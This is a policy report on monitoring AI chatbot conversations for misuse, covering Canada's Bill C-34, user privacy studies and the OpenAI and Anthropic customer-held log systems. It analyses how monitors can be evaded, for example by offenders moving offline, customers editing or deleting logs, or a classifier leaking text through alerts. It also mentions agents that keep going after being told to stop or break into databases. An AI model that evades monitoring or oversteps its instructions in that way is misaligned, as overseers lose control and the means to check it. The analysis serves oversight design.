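Canada's privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government considered whether to make such disclosures compulsory. Its Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026, lets companies decide whether to disclose but requires them to explain their decision.

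Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) would require the chatbot providers it covers to publish any criteria and procedures they use to decide when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force. They would also have to report how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supports this approach. A review after five years would consider whether reporting to police should become mandatory (Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*). A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*).

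If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill does require the service to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A chatbot can't respond to a threat it hasn't detected, so in practice the provider would have to check every message, although the government says the bill wouldn't require companies to monitor proactively for all harmful content. The provider could do this with scan and discard, without storing anything.

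The duty would probably apply to the main general-purpose assistants. The bill covers systems *capable* of simulating a sustained human-like relationship over several sessions, and Geist argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. Regulations would still have to set the minimum number of users and any exemptions. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Torys, the most serious offences could bring fines of 5% of global revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

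Critics fear that companies will report too much even without a duty to report. An Epoch Times article on the bill argues that unclear obligations and large penalties will lead companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. That argument is weaker because the bill doesn't directly penalize a failure to call the police. But a company that has to publish its criteria and defend them to a regulator may prefer a lower threshold for reporting, especially after an attack.

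A mandatory duty would create stronger incentives of this kind. Geist (2026) argued in March that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges, which Canada's earlier online-harms proposal had deliberately avoided. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* favours regulating chatbots but warns against starting with compulsory reporting, because of privacy and constitutional concerns. The constitutional question is whether a company that must search conversations for the police is conducting a state search. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights at issue, even though the bill makes reporting voluntary.

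C-34 is not yet law. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). By 5 December, one day of testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to the media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026) in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the Commons and the Senate.

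Further proposals may follow. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a Criminal Code change to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija noted that he might have meant either C-34 or a separate law (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

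### American laws on threats and crises

US states have mostly required chatbot providers to help users in a crisis, not to report those users. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires providers of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2026). Since 5 November 2025, New York has required providers to refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Neither law requires a provider to call the police about a user who threatens someone else.

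A proposed California law, the PAUSE Act, would also cover threats to others. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would require companion chatbots to respond to "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. The response would begin with a warning to the user.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, requires developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law limits the term "critical safety incident" to events such as a catastrophe caused by a model or a loss of control over one, so a user's plan to attack a school wouldn't normally qualify.

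The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), drafted for legislators by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, would instead bar companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. Unless such a law had an emergency exception like the SCA's, a provider that found a credible plan for an attack would have to wait for the police to obtain a warrant, which they might not know to seek.

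## How users and business customers respond to monitoring

A business may reject monitoring that the law allows because it has promised its own clients stricter confidentiality than the law requires. Anthropic faced this problem on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with the 30-day storage rule.

### Which businesses held back

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, offered Fable 5 on launch day but only to customers who opted in. Harvey (2026) warned them that Anthropic would keep their inputs, outputs and documents, contrary to Harvey's existing contracts, and that all processing would happen in the United States. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted that the model would be "a giant no on client work".

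GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, also left the model off by default for business customers of its coding assistant, Copilot. By turning it on, an administrator acknowledged the storage requirement, according to GitHub (2026). Under GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026), businesses can have new models switched on automatically, except those that require data retention.

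Microsoft was selling access to Fable 5 through GitHub, but it was stricter with its own staff. A day after the launch, Juby Babu of Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that the company was limiting employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the new terms, because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) described the restriction as a temporary ban.

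According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning for AI models, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the private test questions. A private test loses much of its value if a developer might see the questions, so the foundation had reason to refuse even if it trusted Anthropic not to train on them.

It is unclear how many customers declined Fable 5. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that "many businesses" did but gave no number. Usage in the first weeks would be a poor guide because US export controls took the model offline for about two weeks, until 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

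Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that business customers were used to having nothing stored, so the rule was likely to be unpopular and could cost the company sales. According to Axios, OpenAI previewed its alternative the next week.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* argues that customers objected only to who reviewed their logs, never to the review itself. This fits law firms and banks, which have staff cleared to read privileged or non-public information, but not the ARC Prize Foundation, which didn't want Anthropic to hold its benchmark questions at all. Having a vendor store the logs also creates work for a bank even if nobody reads them, because the bank has to tell its customers about the new vendor, change contracts and audit how the vendor keeps the data.

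### Storage is still the default

On 20 August, Reuters' Deborah Sophia reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. The retention period would still be 30 days. Her source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months, so it wasn't simply a response to OpenAI's announcement the day before. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention (ZDR) until EFS was ready.

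Thirty-day retention remains the default for every Covered Model, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added in November. The temporary option of zero data retention (ZDR) covers only the Fable models, not Mythos. Some headlines gave the impression that the rule was gone, including *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), although the article explains that only eligible customers get ZDR. The Stack reported more accurately that customers would still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

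Some products built on Claude may pass the exemption on to their business users, but Anthropic can change or withdraw it. GitHub (2026) says the exemption expires for Copilot customers at the end of the calendar year, after which they will need EFS to keep using the models. Harvey (2026) kept Fable 5.1 as an opt-in model even though the exemption was available.

Large companies had the most influence on the new design. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally systemically important. According to Anthropic, these customers "generally understood" the security value of retention, but many found it hard to work with. Help Net Security points out that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. Their views, though good evidence of what a bank needs, are weak evidence of what a ten-person clinic would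 accept.

### What individual users know and do

Consumers can't negotiate terms, and many don't know what the terms are. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 3,270 UK adults, about a third of whom used chatbots at least once a week. Most of these regular users didn't know that providers could train models on their chats or that users could opt out. About half said they removed or changed sensitive details before sending information to a chatbot. The questions were about training, so they don't show how many people know that staff may read flagged chats. That number may well be lower, since ChatGPT and Claude have a setting for training but none for abuse monitoring.

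People regard their chats as private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered it more sensitive than the contents of emails but less sensitive than phone calls. Their concern about privacy was moderate, averaging about half a standard deviation above neutral. Yet nearly half said they had discussed health with ChatGPT, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

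The findings above all come from stated attitudes and self-reports. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) instead observed ten people completing tasks with a chatbot. Eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information and shared most of what was in their task material. When the researchers added a panel that pointed out sensitive details, all ten became aware of them, but only one looked for details the panel had missed. Four others noticed missed details, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were some, but did nothing.

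Ten people are too few to estimate how common such behaviour is, and participants may be less careful with details in a set task than with their own. The change between the two sessions still suggests that people respond much more to a warning while typing than to what they know in general. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven people who had used a similar panel said it had made them more cautious. One planned to remove or fake private details in future. The study doesn't show whether their caution lasted.

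Knowing how much a chatbot can read doesn't necessarily drive people away either. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict people's privacy choices, summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Many respondents underestimated how much the bots could read, but even well-informed respondents typically kept using the bots because they found them useful.

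Providers can't treat continued use as consent to monitoring because, while some users have weighed the risk and accepted it, others have never heard of it.

### What people stop asking

The best evidence that monitoring stops people from looking things up comes from older technology. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method. The study measured actual behaviour on a large scale, although other news may have contributed to the fall. People may also fear a government more than a company that mostly bans accounts.

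A randomised experiment published by Ford and colleagues in 1997 is a closer parallel to a chatbot that promises privacy with exceptions. Ford and colleagues asked 562 Californian teenagers to imagine visiting a doctor. Of those promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would come back, compared with 62% of those told about exceptions such as a risk of serious harm.

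The teenagers were only imagining a visit, so the real effects could be smaller or larger. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, an honest notice about monitoring would deter a noticeable minority, including some who need help. There seems to be no published study like this on misuse monitoring of AI chats. A provider could run one by showing a plain notice to a random sample of users and comparing how often they and other users later mention health, legal trouble or distress. Aggregate analysis could measure the difference without anyone reading the conversations.

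### The argument for confidentiality

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, after a court ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. The law protects those conversations because people who fear exposure withhold facts that the professional needs. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks a chatbot whether a lump is dangerous or whether they have committed a crime.

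In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If even a few per cent of them feared that a stranger would read their messages and stopped talking to ChatGPT, that would be tens of thousands of people, though some might turn to a friend or a doctor instead.

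A legal privilege would mainly stop courts and opposing parties from obtaining or using a conversation. It wouldn't by itself stop a provider from scanning one, which many users might not expect. Altman's fuller version of the proposal, from September 2025, keeps automated monitoring for serious misuse and allows human review of the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. This would be weaker than medical confidentiality, since doctors don't normally scan everything a patient says for rule violations. OpenAI also has an interest in a privilege, which could keep users' chats out of lawsuits against the company.

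Supporters of monitoring reply that people expect a company to act when it can see a threat. Even professional confidentiality has this limit. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers and victims' families blamed OpenAI for not calling the police. Their reaction is strong evidence of political pressure, but they aren't a representative sample of the public, and they knew how the case ended. Almost everyone would want a planned school shooting reported, so a more useful survey would ask how many harmless people's chats respondents would let staff read to find one attacker.

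The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A law could keep chats out of divorce cases and copyright suits and still let a provider warn the police about an imminent attack. The dispute is about the cases in between. If reviewers also read chats to enforce rules on gambling or ghost-written essays, the exception to confidentiality becomes so broad that the promise means little. A narrow exception for serious violence and major cyberattacks would preserve most of what both sides want.

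### Moving to unmonitored services

Some users may leave because of monitoring. They can switch to a service such as Proton's Lumo, which encrypts saved chats so that the company can't read them. They can also use an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, on their own computer so that no provider sees the conversation.

A privacy scare can quickly drive many people to a rival service. When WhatsApp announced new terms in January 2021, weekly downloads of the encrypted messaging app Signal rose from about 250,000 to nearly 9 million, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower. Elon Musk had recommended Signal that week, so the terms weren't the only cause. WhatsApp still kept about two billion users, many of whom presumably stayed because their friends did. Chatbot users don't have that reason to stay, but they may be unwilling to give up a stronger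 model.

In June, GitHub kept zero data retention for all the other Claude models in Copilot, so a business that refused the 30-day retention rule could keep using Claude Opus 4.8. Open-weight models weren't automatically available as an alternative, because GitHub's default policy excludes them as well.

Some abusers already work outside any provider's view. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported in 2023 that offenders were using freely available image models offline, where no company could detect them. This doesn't show that monitoring drove them offline, since they might have chosen those models because hosted ones refused their requests. Other offenders evidently accept the risk of detection to use a better model. The group whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage used Claude at every stage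 of its attacks, even though Anthropic openly monitors for such activity.

Displacement can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose 100 people misuse a service, 60 of them careless and 40 careful, and the monitor catches 90% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones. If 30 of the careful ones then move to private models, the results change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
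| Offenders on the service | 100 | 70 |
| Offenders caught | 62 | 56 |
| Detection rate on the service | 62% | 80% |
| Offenders not caught anywhere | 38 | 44 |

The provider would see its detection rate rise by 18 percentage points while six more offenders escaped detection. The monitoring might still have reduced total harm if the 30 who left ended up with much weaker models, but this benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. Providers can't measure displacement from their own logs, because a user who leaves to avoid monitoring looks the same there as one who lost interest.

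### What each design asks people to trust

Telling people that monitoring serves a good cause may do little to gain their trust. The survey of 300 ChatGPT users also presented scenarios in which someone shared chatbot data. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made the sharing more acceptable, but the recipient and purpose made no significant difference. *PrivacySIM* reproduces a scenario of this kind, in which ChatGPT conversations go to a large American technology company to help fight terrorism. Sharing data with another company differs from checking it internally, so the result may not fully apply to misuse monitoring. Anonymisation also has limited use here, since a provider must identify an account to ban it.

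*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews in which some participants wanted more practical safeguards for empathetic chatbots. About half wanted to know who could access their conversations, a few wanted automatic deletion, and one wanted independent proof that companies delete chats as promised. The five designs differ in how far they could meet these requests.

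| Design | What people have to trust | What would let them check |
|---|---|---|
| Store all and read on a flag | Staff obey the access rules, and the provider deletes on time | Access records and deletion audits |
| Store only on a flag | The classifier rarely flags legitimate use | False-positive rates for different groups of users |
| Scan and discard | The provider really deletes the text, and wrong scores don't lead to bans | Deletion audits and figures on successful appeals |
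| Aggregate analysis | Summaries omit identifying details, and staff rarely trace them to accounts | Leak tests and a count of traced accounts |
| Leave the logs with the customer | The provider's software sends back only the limited signal it describes | Independent inspection of the software |

A promise about staff access is the easiest to make and the hardest for users to check, because they can't see when a curious employee looks at their data. Trusting a company's staff is also separate from trusting its classifier. A security tester may fully trust the staff and still lose an account to repeated false flags, so published error rates would help that tester more than a stricter access rule.

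A technical barrier is stronger than a promise because it can prevent staff from reading a conversation even if they want to. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the company's software still has to process readable text. Customers behind such a barrier still depend on the classifier's accuracy. So far, only businesses get this kind of protection. OpenAI's system doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic designed its own for enterprises, so someone who describes an illness from a personal account still relies on the company's promise.

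## Keeping the logs with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems for businesses that want the strongest models but won't let a provider hold their conversations. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. With either system, the customer can store the text while automated software searches it for misuse that shows only across several requests. The systems differ most in what happens after the software finds something. With PSP, OpenAI receives a short signal and decides whether to act against the account, while EFS sends alerts to the customer's own security team.

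### How Private Safety Processing works

In its August preview, OpenAI describes PSP for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) roughly as follows:

1. The customer's program sends a request, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check that exchange by itself.
2. The text stays in storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related exchanges together. They look for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, or an AI agent that keeps going after someone told it to stop.
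4. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category of the activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to restrict the account. Its staff can't open the conversation, even after a flag.

The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and may choose to send some of them to OpenAI, for instance to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

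Customers must set up the storage themselves and meet other technical and operational requirements, for which OpenAI refers them to a setup guide. The preview doesn't say how many days of text the software needs, which matters because a short window would miss slow campaigns.

### Private Retention

OpenAI also said in August that it was developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Its developer documentation now describes *Private Retention with PSP* (formerly Eyes Off), which keeps encrypted logs on servers OpenAI manages but normally bars staff from reading them.

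Private Retention may be the option from the preview, but OpenAI doesn't state in its documentation who holds the keys to these logs. It describes a separate feature that lets customers manage their own keys for application state, but doesn't mention abuse logs there. If the customer holds the keys, OpenAI's staff have no direct way to decrypt the stored logs; otherwise, a company rule keeps them out.

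Customers may not have a choice about Private Retention. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only to deal with severe risks, but the documentation requires only advance written notice for Private Retention. Private Retention supports just three of OpenAI's programming interfaces, while ZDR also covers image generation, embeddings and live speech. A customer that OpenAI moves to Private Retention may therefore have to change some of its products.

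### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic lets customers turn on each of EFS's three parts separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review. A company that turned on only the storage part would hold the logs, but Anthropic's staff could presumably still read them.

With all three turned on, prompts and outputs go to the customer's cloud storage. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* gives this window as 30 days, the same period Anthropic requires for logs it holds itself. The systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen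 credentials. They can also detect AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. The team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

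On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon would therefore not have to trust another company with the logs.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option |
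| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What software reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or, on Bedrock and Google Cloud, by the cloud provider |
| Period covered | The preview gives none | Rolling window of 30 days |
| Who receives the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer, whose team reports back to Anthropic |
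| Who decides what to do | OpenAI decides on enforcement; the customer can appeal | The customer handles the case; the announcement gives no rule for action by Anthropic |
| Status in December 2026 | Documented for approved customers, without a launch date | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |

### How far the rollout has got

The EFS beta covers Anthropic's own platform, that platform's AWS version, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Foundry due to follow. Customers have to request access through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, and filling it in doesn't guarantee a place. Everyone else stays on Anthropic's 30-day storage or its temporary ZDR arrangement.

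PSP's progress is harder to establish. In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now presents PSP as an existing service and refers readers to the white paper for details of Private Retention, but it doesn't include a launch date or the number of customers using PSP.

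### "Staff can't see it" and "our systems can't see it"

Even if a provider promises that its staff can't read a conversation, its systems may still be able to. Encryption protects stored text from someone who steals the disk. But to judge whether five conversations are parts of one attack, software has to decrypt them, which puts readable text in a computer's memory. Someone who controls that computer and its software could, in principle, copy the text elsewhere.

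The provider also handles readable text whenever its model answers a question, so a customer that doesn't trust the provider at all can't safely use a hosted model. Monitoring gathers more of that text in one place. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 prompts a day and an intruder controls the provider's systems for one hour. With ordinary ZDR, the intruder could read about 40 prompts as they pass through. If the monitoring software can open a 30-day log, the intruder might get access to 30,000.

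The customer can reduce this risk by holding the encryption keys. It can then withdraw the software's access, and an audit log can record each time the software uses a key. However, neither measure shows what the software did with the text after decrypting it.

Where the software runs also matters, because a customer who runs it in their own environment can block every outgoing connection except the one for alerts. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described monitoring by "automated systems we provide to you" on infrastructure the customer owns, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. But Anthropic tells customers that their cloud provider may charge them for data leaving storage, which suggests that in some deployments the software reads the logs from outside.

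### Confidential computing and remote attestation

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to protect data while a program is working on it. The program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of the computer whose memory stays encrypted except when the processor needs it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that this protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. The same protection would keep out an employee who administers the machine.

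The customer also needs to know which program is running inside. *Remote attestation* provides the evidence, and a monitoring system could use it like this:

1. The provider publishes a *measurement* of its monitoring program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. When the program starts, the processor measures what it has actually loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
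3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the two measurements.
4. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to the protected environment. If they don't, the logs stay encrypted.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar sequence for protecting a developer's model on someone else's computer, in which the key reaches the protected environment only after the checks succeed.

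Attestation can show that the program hasn't changed, but someone still has to inspect it to find out whether it leaks text, and providers have good reason to keep their classifiers secret from offenders. One solution would be to put the secret classifier inside a small, openly inspected program that limits what can leave. If this program allows 20 categories and five levels of severity, there are 100 possible alerts, and each can carry at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. An ordinary message of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, so a classifier designed to leak it uncompressed would need about 1,200 alerts, which the customer would probably notice. The outer program would also have to send alerts at fixed times, because their timing could carry information too.

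Hardware protection has other limits. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new version of the classifier has a new measurement. A provider that wants to respond to a new attack within hours can't wait for 500 customers to approve the change, but if it can approve updates itself, the customers' check gives them much less assurance.

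Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions confidential computing or attestation, though both companies have worked on these techniques. Tetali argues that they can support safety monitoring without routine human access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a paper on using them to run AI models. That work makes it plausible that PSP and EFS will use them, but doesn't show that either does.

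Meta has documented its design for WhatsApp in much more detail. Its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) covers the hardware, how the system produces an attestation and how the other side verifies it.

### A stolen key

Suppose a thief gets an accounting firm's API key and uses it to write hacking tools. With EFS, the alert goes to the firm, whose staff can confirm the misuse within minutes because they know nobody there writes such tools. They can then cancel the key. A reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess whether the firm had started selling security tests.

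PSP also alerts the firm, and OpenAI can use its own signal to restrict the account before anyone at the firm is awake. This would stop the thief sooner but might also cut off the firm's legitimate work.

Customer-held logs work well here if someone reads the alerts promptly. If the theft begins on Friday evening and the firm's only IT manager doesn't look until Monday morning, the thief may go unnoticed for about 60 hours. A thief who has also broken into the firm's cloud account could delete the alerts and the logs. The firm can reduce that risk by using storage that blocks deletion until a fixed date.

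### A dishonest employee

Suppose an engineer at a large insurer uses the company's account to plan a break-in at a former employer. The insurer's security team receives the alert and can find out who sent the requests, whether that person's job includes security testing, and what else they did on the company network. The team is much better placed to confirm the misuse than a provider that sees only the conversations.

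The insurer may not want to share what it learns, though. It could dismiss the engineer quietly to avoid publicity, without warning the intended victim. The engineer could then continue from a personal account. With PSP, OpenAI would know that someone in an organisation of perhaps 5,000 people had done something serious, but it couldn't work out whom to ban from the category and severity alone. If the engineer belongs to the security team, they might be the first person to read the alert, so companies should send alerts to people in at least two departments.

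Honest employees also lose some privacy. If a question about an illness is wrongly flagged, many would rather have a stranger at Anthropic read it than a colleague. An employer may log workplace chats anyway, but EFS gives it a new reason to keep and read them.

### A customer that is the abuser

Customer-held logs work worst when the customer itself is misusing the model. If a front company uses a model to run phishing schemes, for example, EFS sends the alert to the people running them. They have no reason to confirm it honestly, and they learn that the monitor has flagged them.

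PSP is better in this case because OpenAI gets a signal without the customer's cooperation. But OpenAI can't read the text to check the signal. It can ban the customer on the score alone, ask for an explanation from people who may lie, or impose Safety Retention so that staff can read future flagged text. OpenAI has promised written notice before it takes the last step, so an offender would have time to stop or leave.

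Both companies restrict who can use these arrangements, which should keep out some front companies. Eligibility checks are likely to work better against newly registered companies than against established businesses that turn to fraud. If Anthropic keeps its real-time checks running under EFS, as it does under the temporary ZDR arrangement, an abusive customer could still lose access over a single flagrant request. That would be much less likely if each request looked harmless.

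### Appeals and links between customers

A provider that holds the text of conversations can check a customer's explanation against what the customer's users typed. If the customer keeps the logs, the provider depends on what the customer sends, and a dishonest customer can leave out the worst conversations or edit them.

In the invented monitoring example, about six in seven of the flags that remained after both stages were wrong. If OpenAI received 70 such signals and every customer replied that it was doing authorised security work, about 60 would be telling the truth, but OpenAI couldn't tell which ones from category and severity.

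Providers could make this evidence more reliable by keeping a cryptographic *hash* of each conversation, a fixed-length fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the text. If the customer later submits the conversations, the provider can hash them again. An edited conversation would produce a different hash, and a missing one would leave a stored hash without a match. The system could add a random number to each conversation before hashing it, to stop anyone from identifying short prompts by hashing guesses. Neither company's announcement describes such a check.

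Offenders may also use several customers' accounts. Suppose a group steals keys from three firms and sends a third of an attack through each. Each firm holds only part of the evidence, and its staff see only their own alerts. Software could compare all three logs, but a bank may object if information about its conversations is used to analyze another company's. Both providers cite misuse across several accounts as a reason for their systems, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software compares activity across customers. With PSP, OpenAI might at least notice three similar signals in the same week.

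A provider's reviewers also learn from seeing many cases. An investigator at Anthropic may recognise a method from attacks through other customers, while a customer's security team may be seeing it for the first time.

### More work for customers, and no cover for consumers

Keeping the logs is usually cheap. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data. A company that makes 100,000 requests a day, at 40 kilobytes each, would hold 120 gigabytes after 30 days. At about two US cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, storing those logs would cost about $2.40 a month. Even if long agent sessions made the logs a hundred times larger, storage would cost about $240 a month.

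The larger cost is staff to configure the system and respond to alerts. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on PSP in a Chinese trade publication, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating misuse but doesn't remove it. A small clinic, unlike a large bank, doesn't have security staff on duty all night, so it might reasonably prefer to let the provider review its alerts.

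A customer that starts keeping logs also becomes a target for hackers and lawyers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had addressed whether a court could order customers to hand over logs they hold in a lawsuit against the provider.

Consumers get none of these options. Most individuals have no cloud storage set up for this. More basically, a person with a personal account is both the customer and the suspect, so sending them the alert would warn the suspect, as it would with a front company. A consumer version would need someone else to confirm flags, or would have to act on automated signals alone. Confidential computing could still keep staff from reading consumers' unflagged chats.

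### Outside checks

By early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Gogia considers PSP technically feasible and expects verification to be the difficult part. That seems right, because most customers can't inspect software that runs on a provider's servers.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. That description could include PSP, but it isn't evidence that any of the four has tested PSP.

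Large customers helped Anthropic design EFS. Wells Fargo says it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Help Net Security quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a group of security chiefs from large banks, as saying that eight of its members worked out who holds the data and the keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". These banks have strong reasons to be careful, so their involvement is some evidence in favor of the design. But Anthropic chose the statements for its announcement and published them almost three months before the beta opened.

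An audit should test whether the software running is the software customers approved, and whether it can send out anything beyond the permitted signals. It should also measure how well misuse is detected. Auditors could run the same simulated misuse campaigns with the provider holding the logs and with customers holding them, including campaigns spread over several customers, and publish how many were detected under each arrangement.
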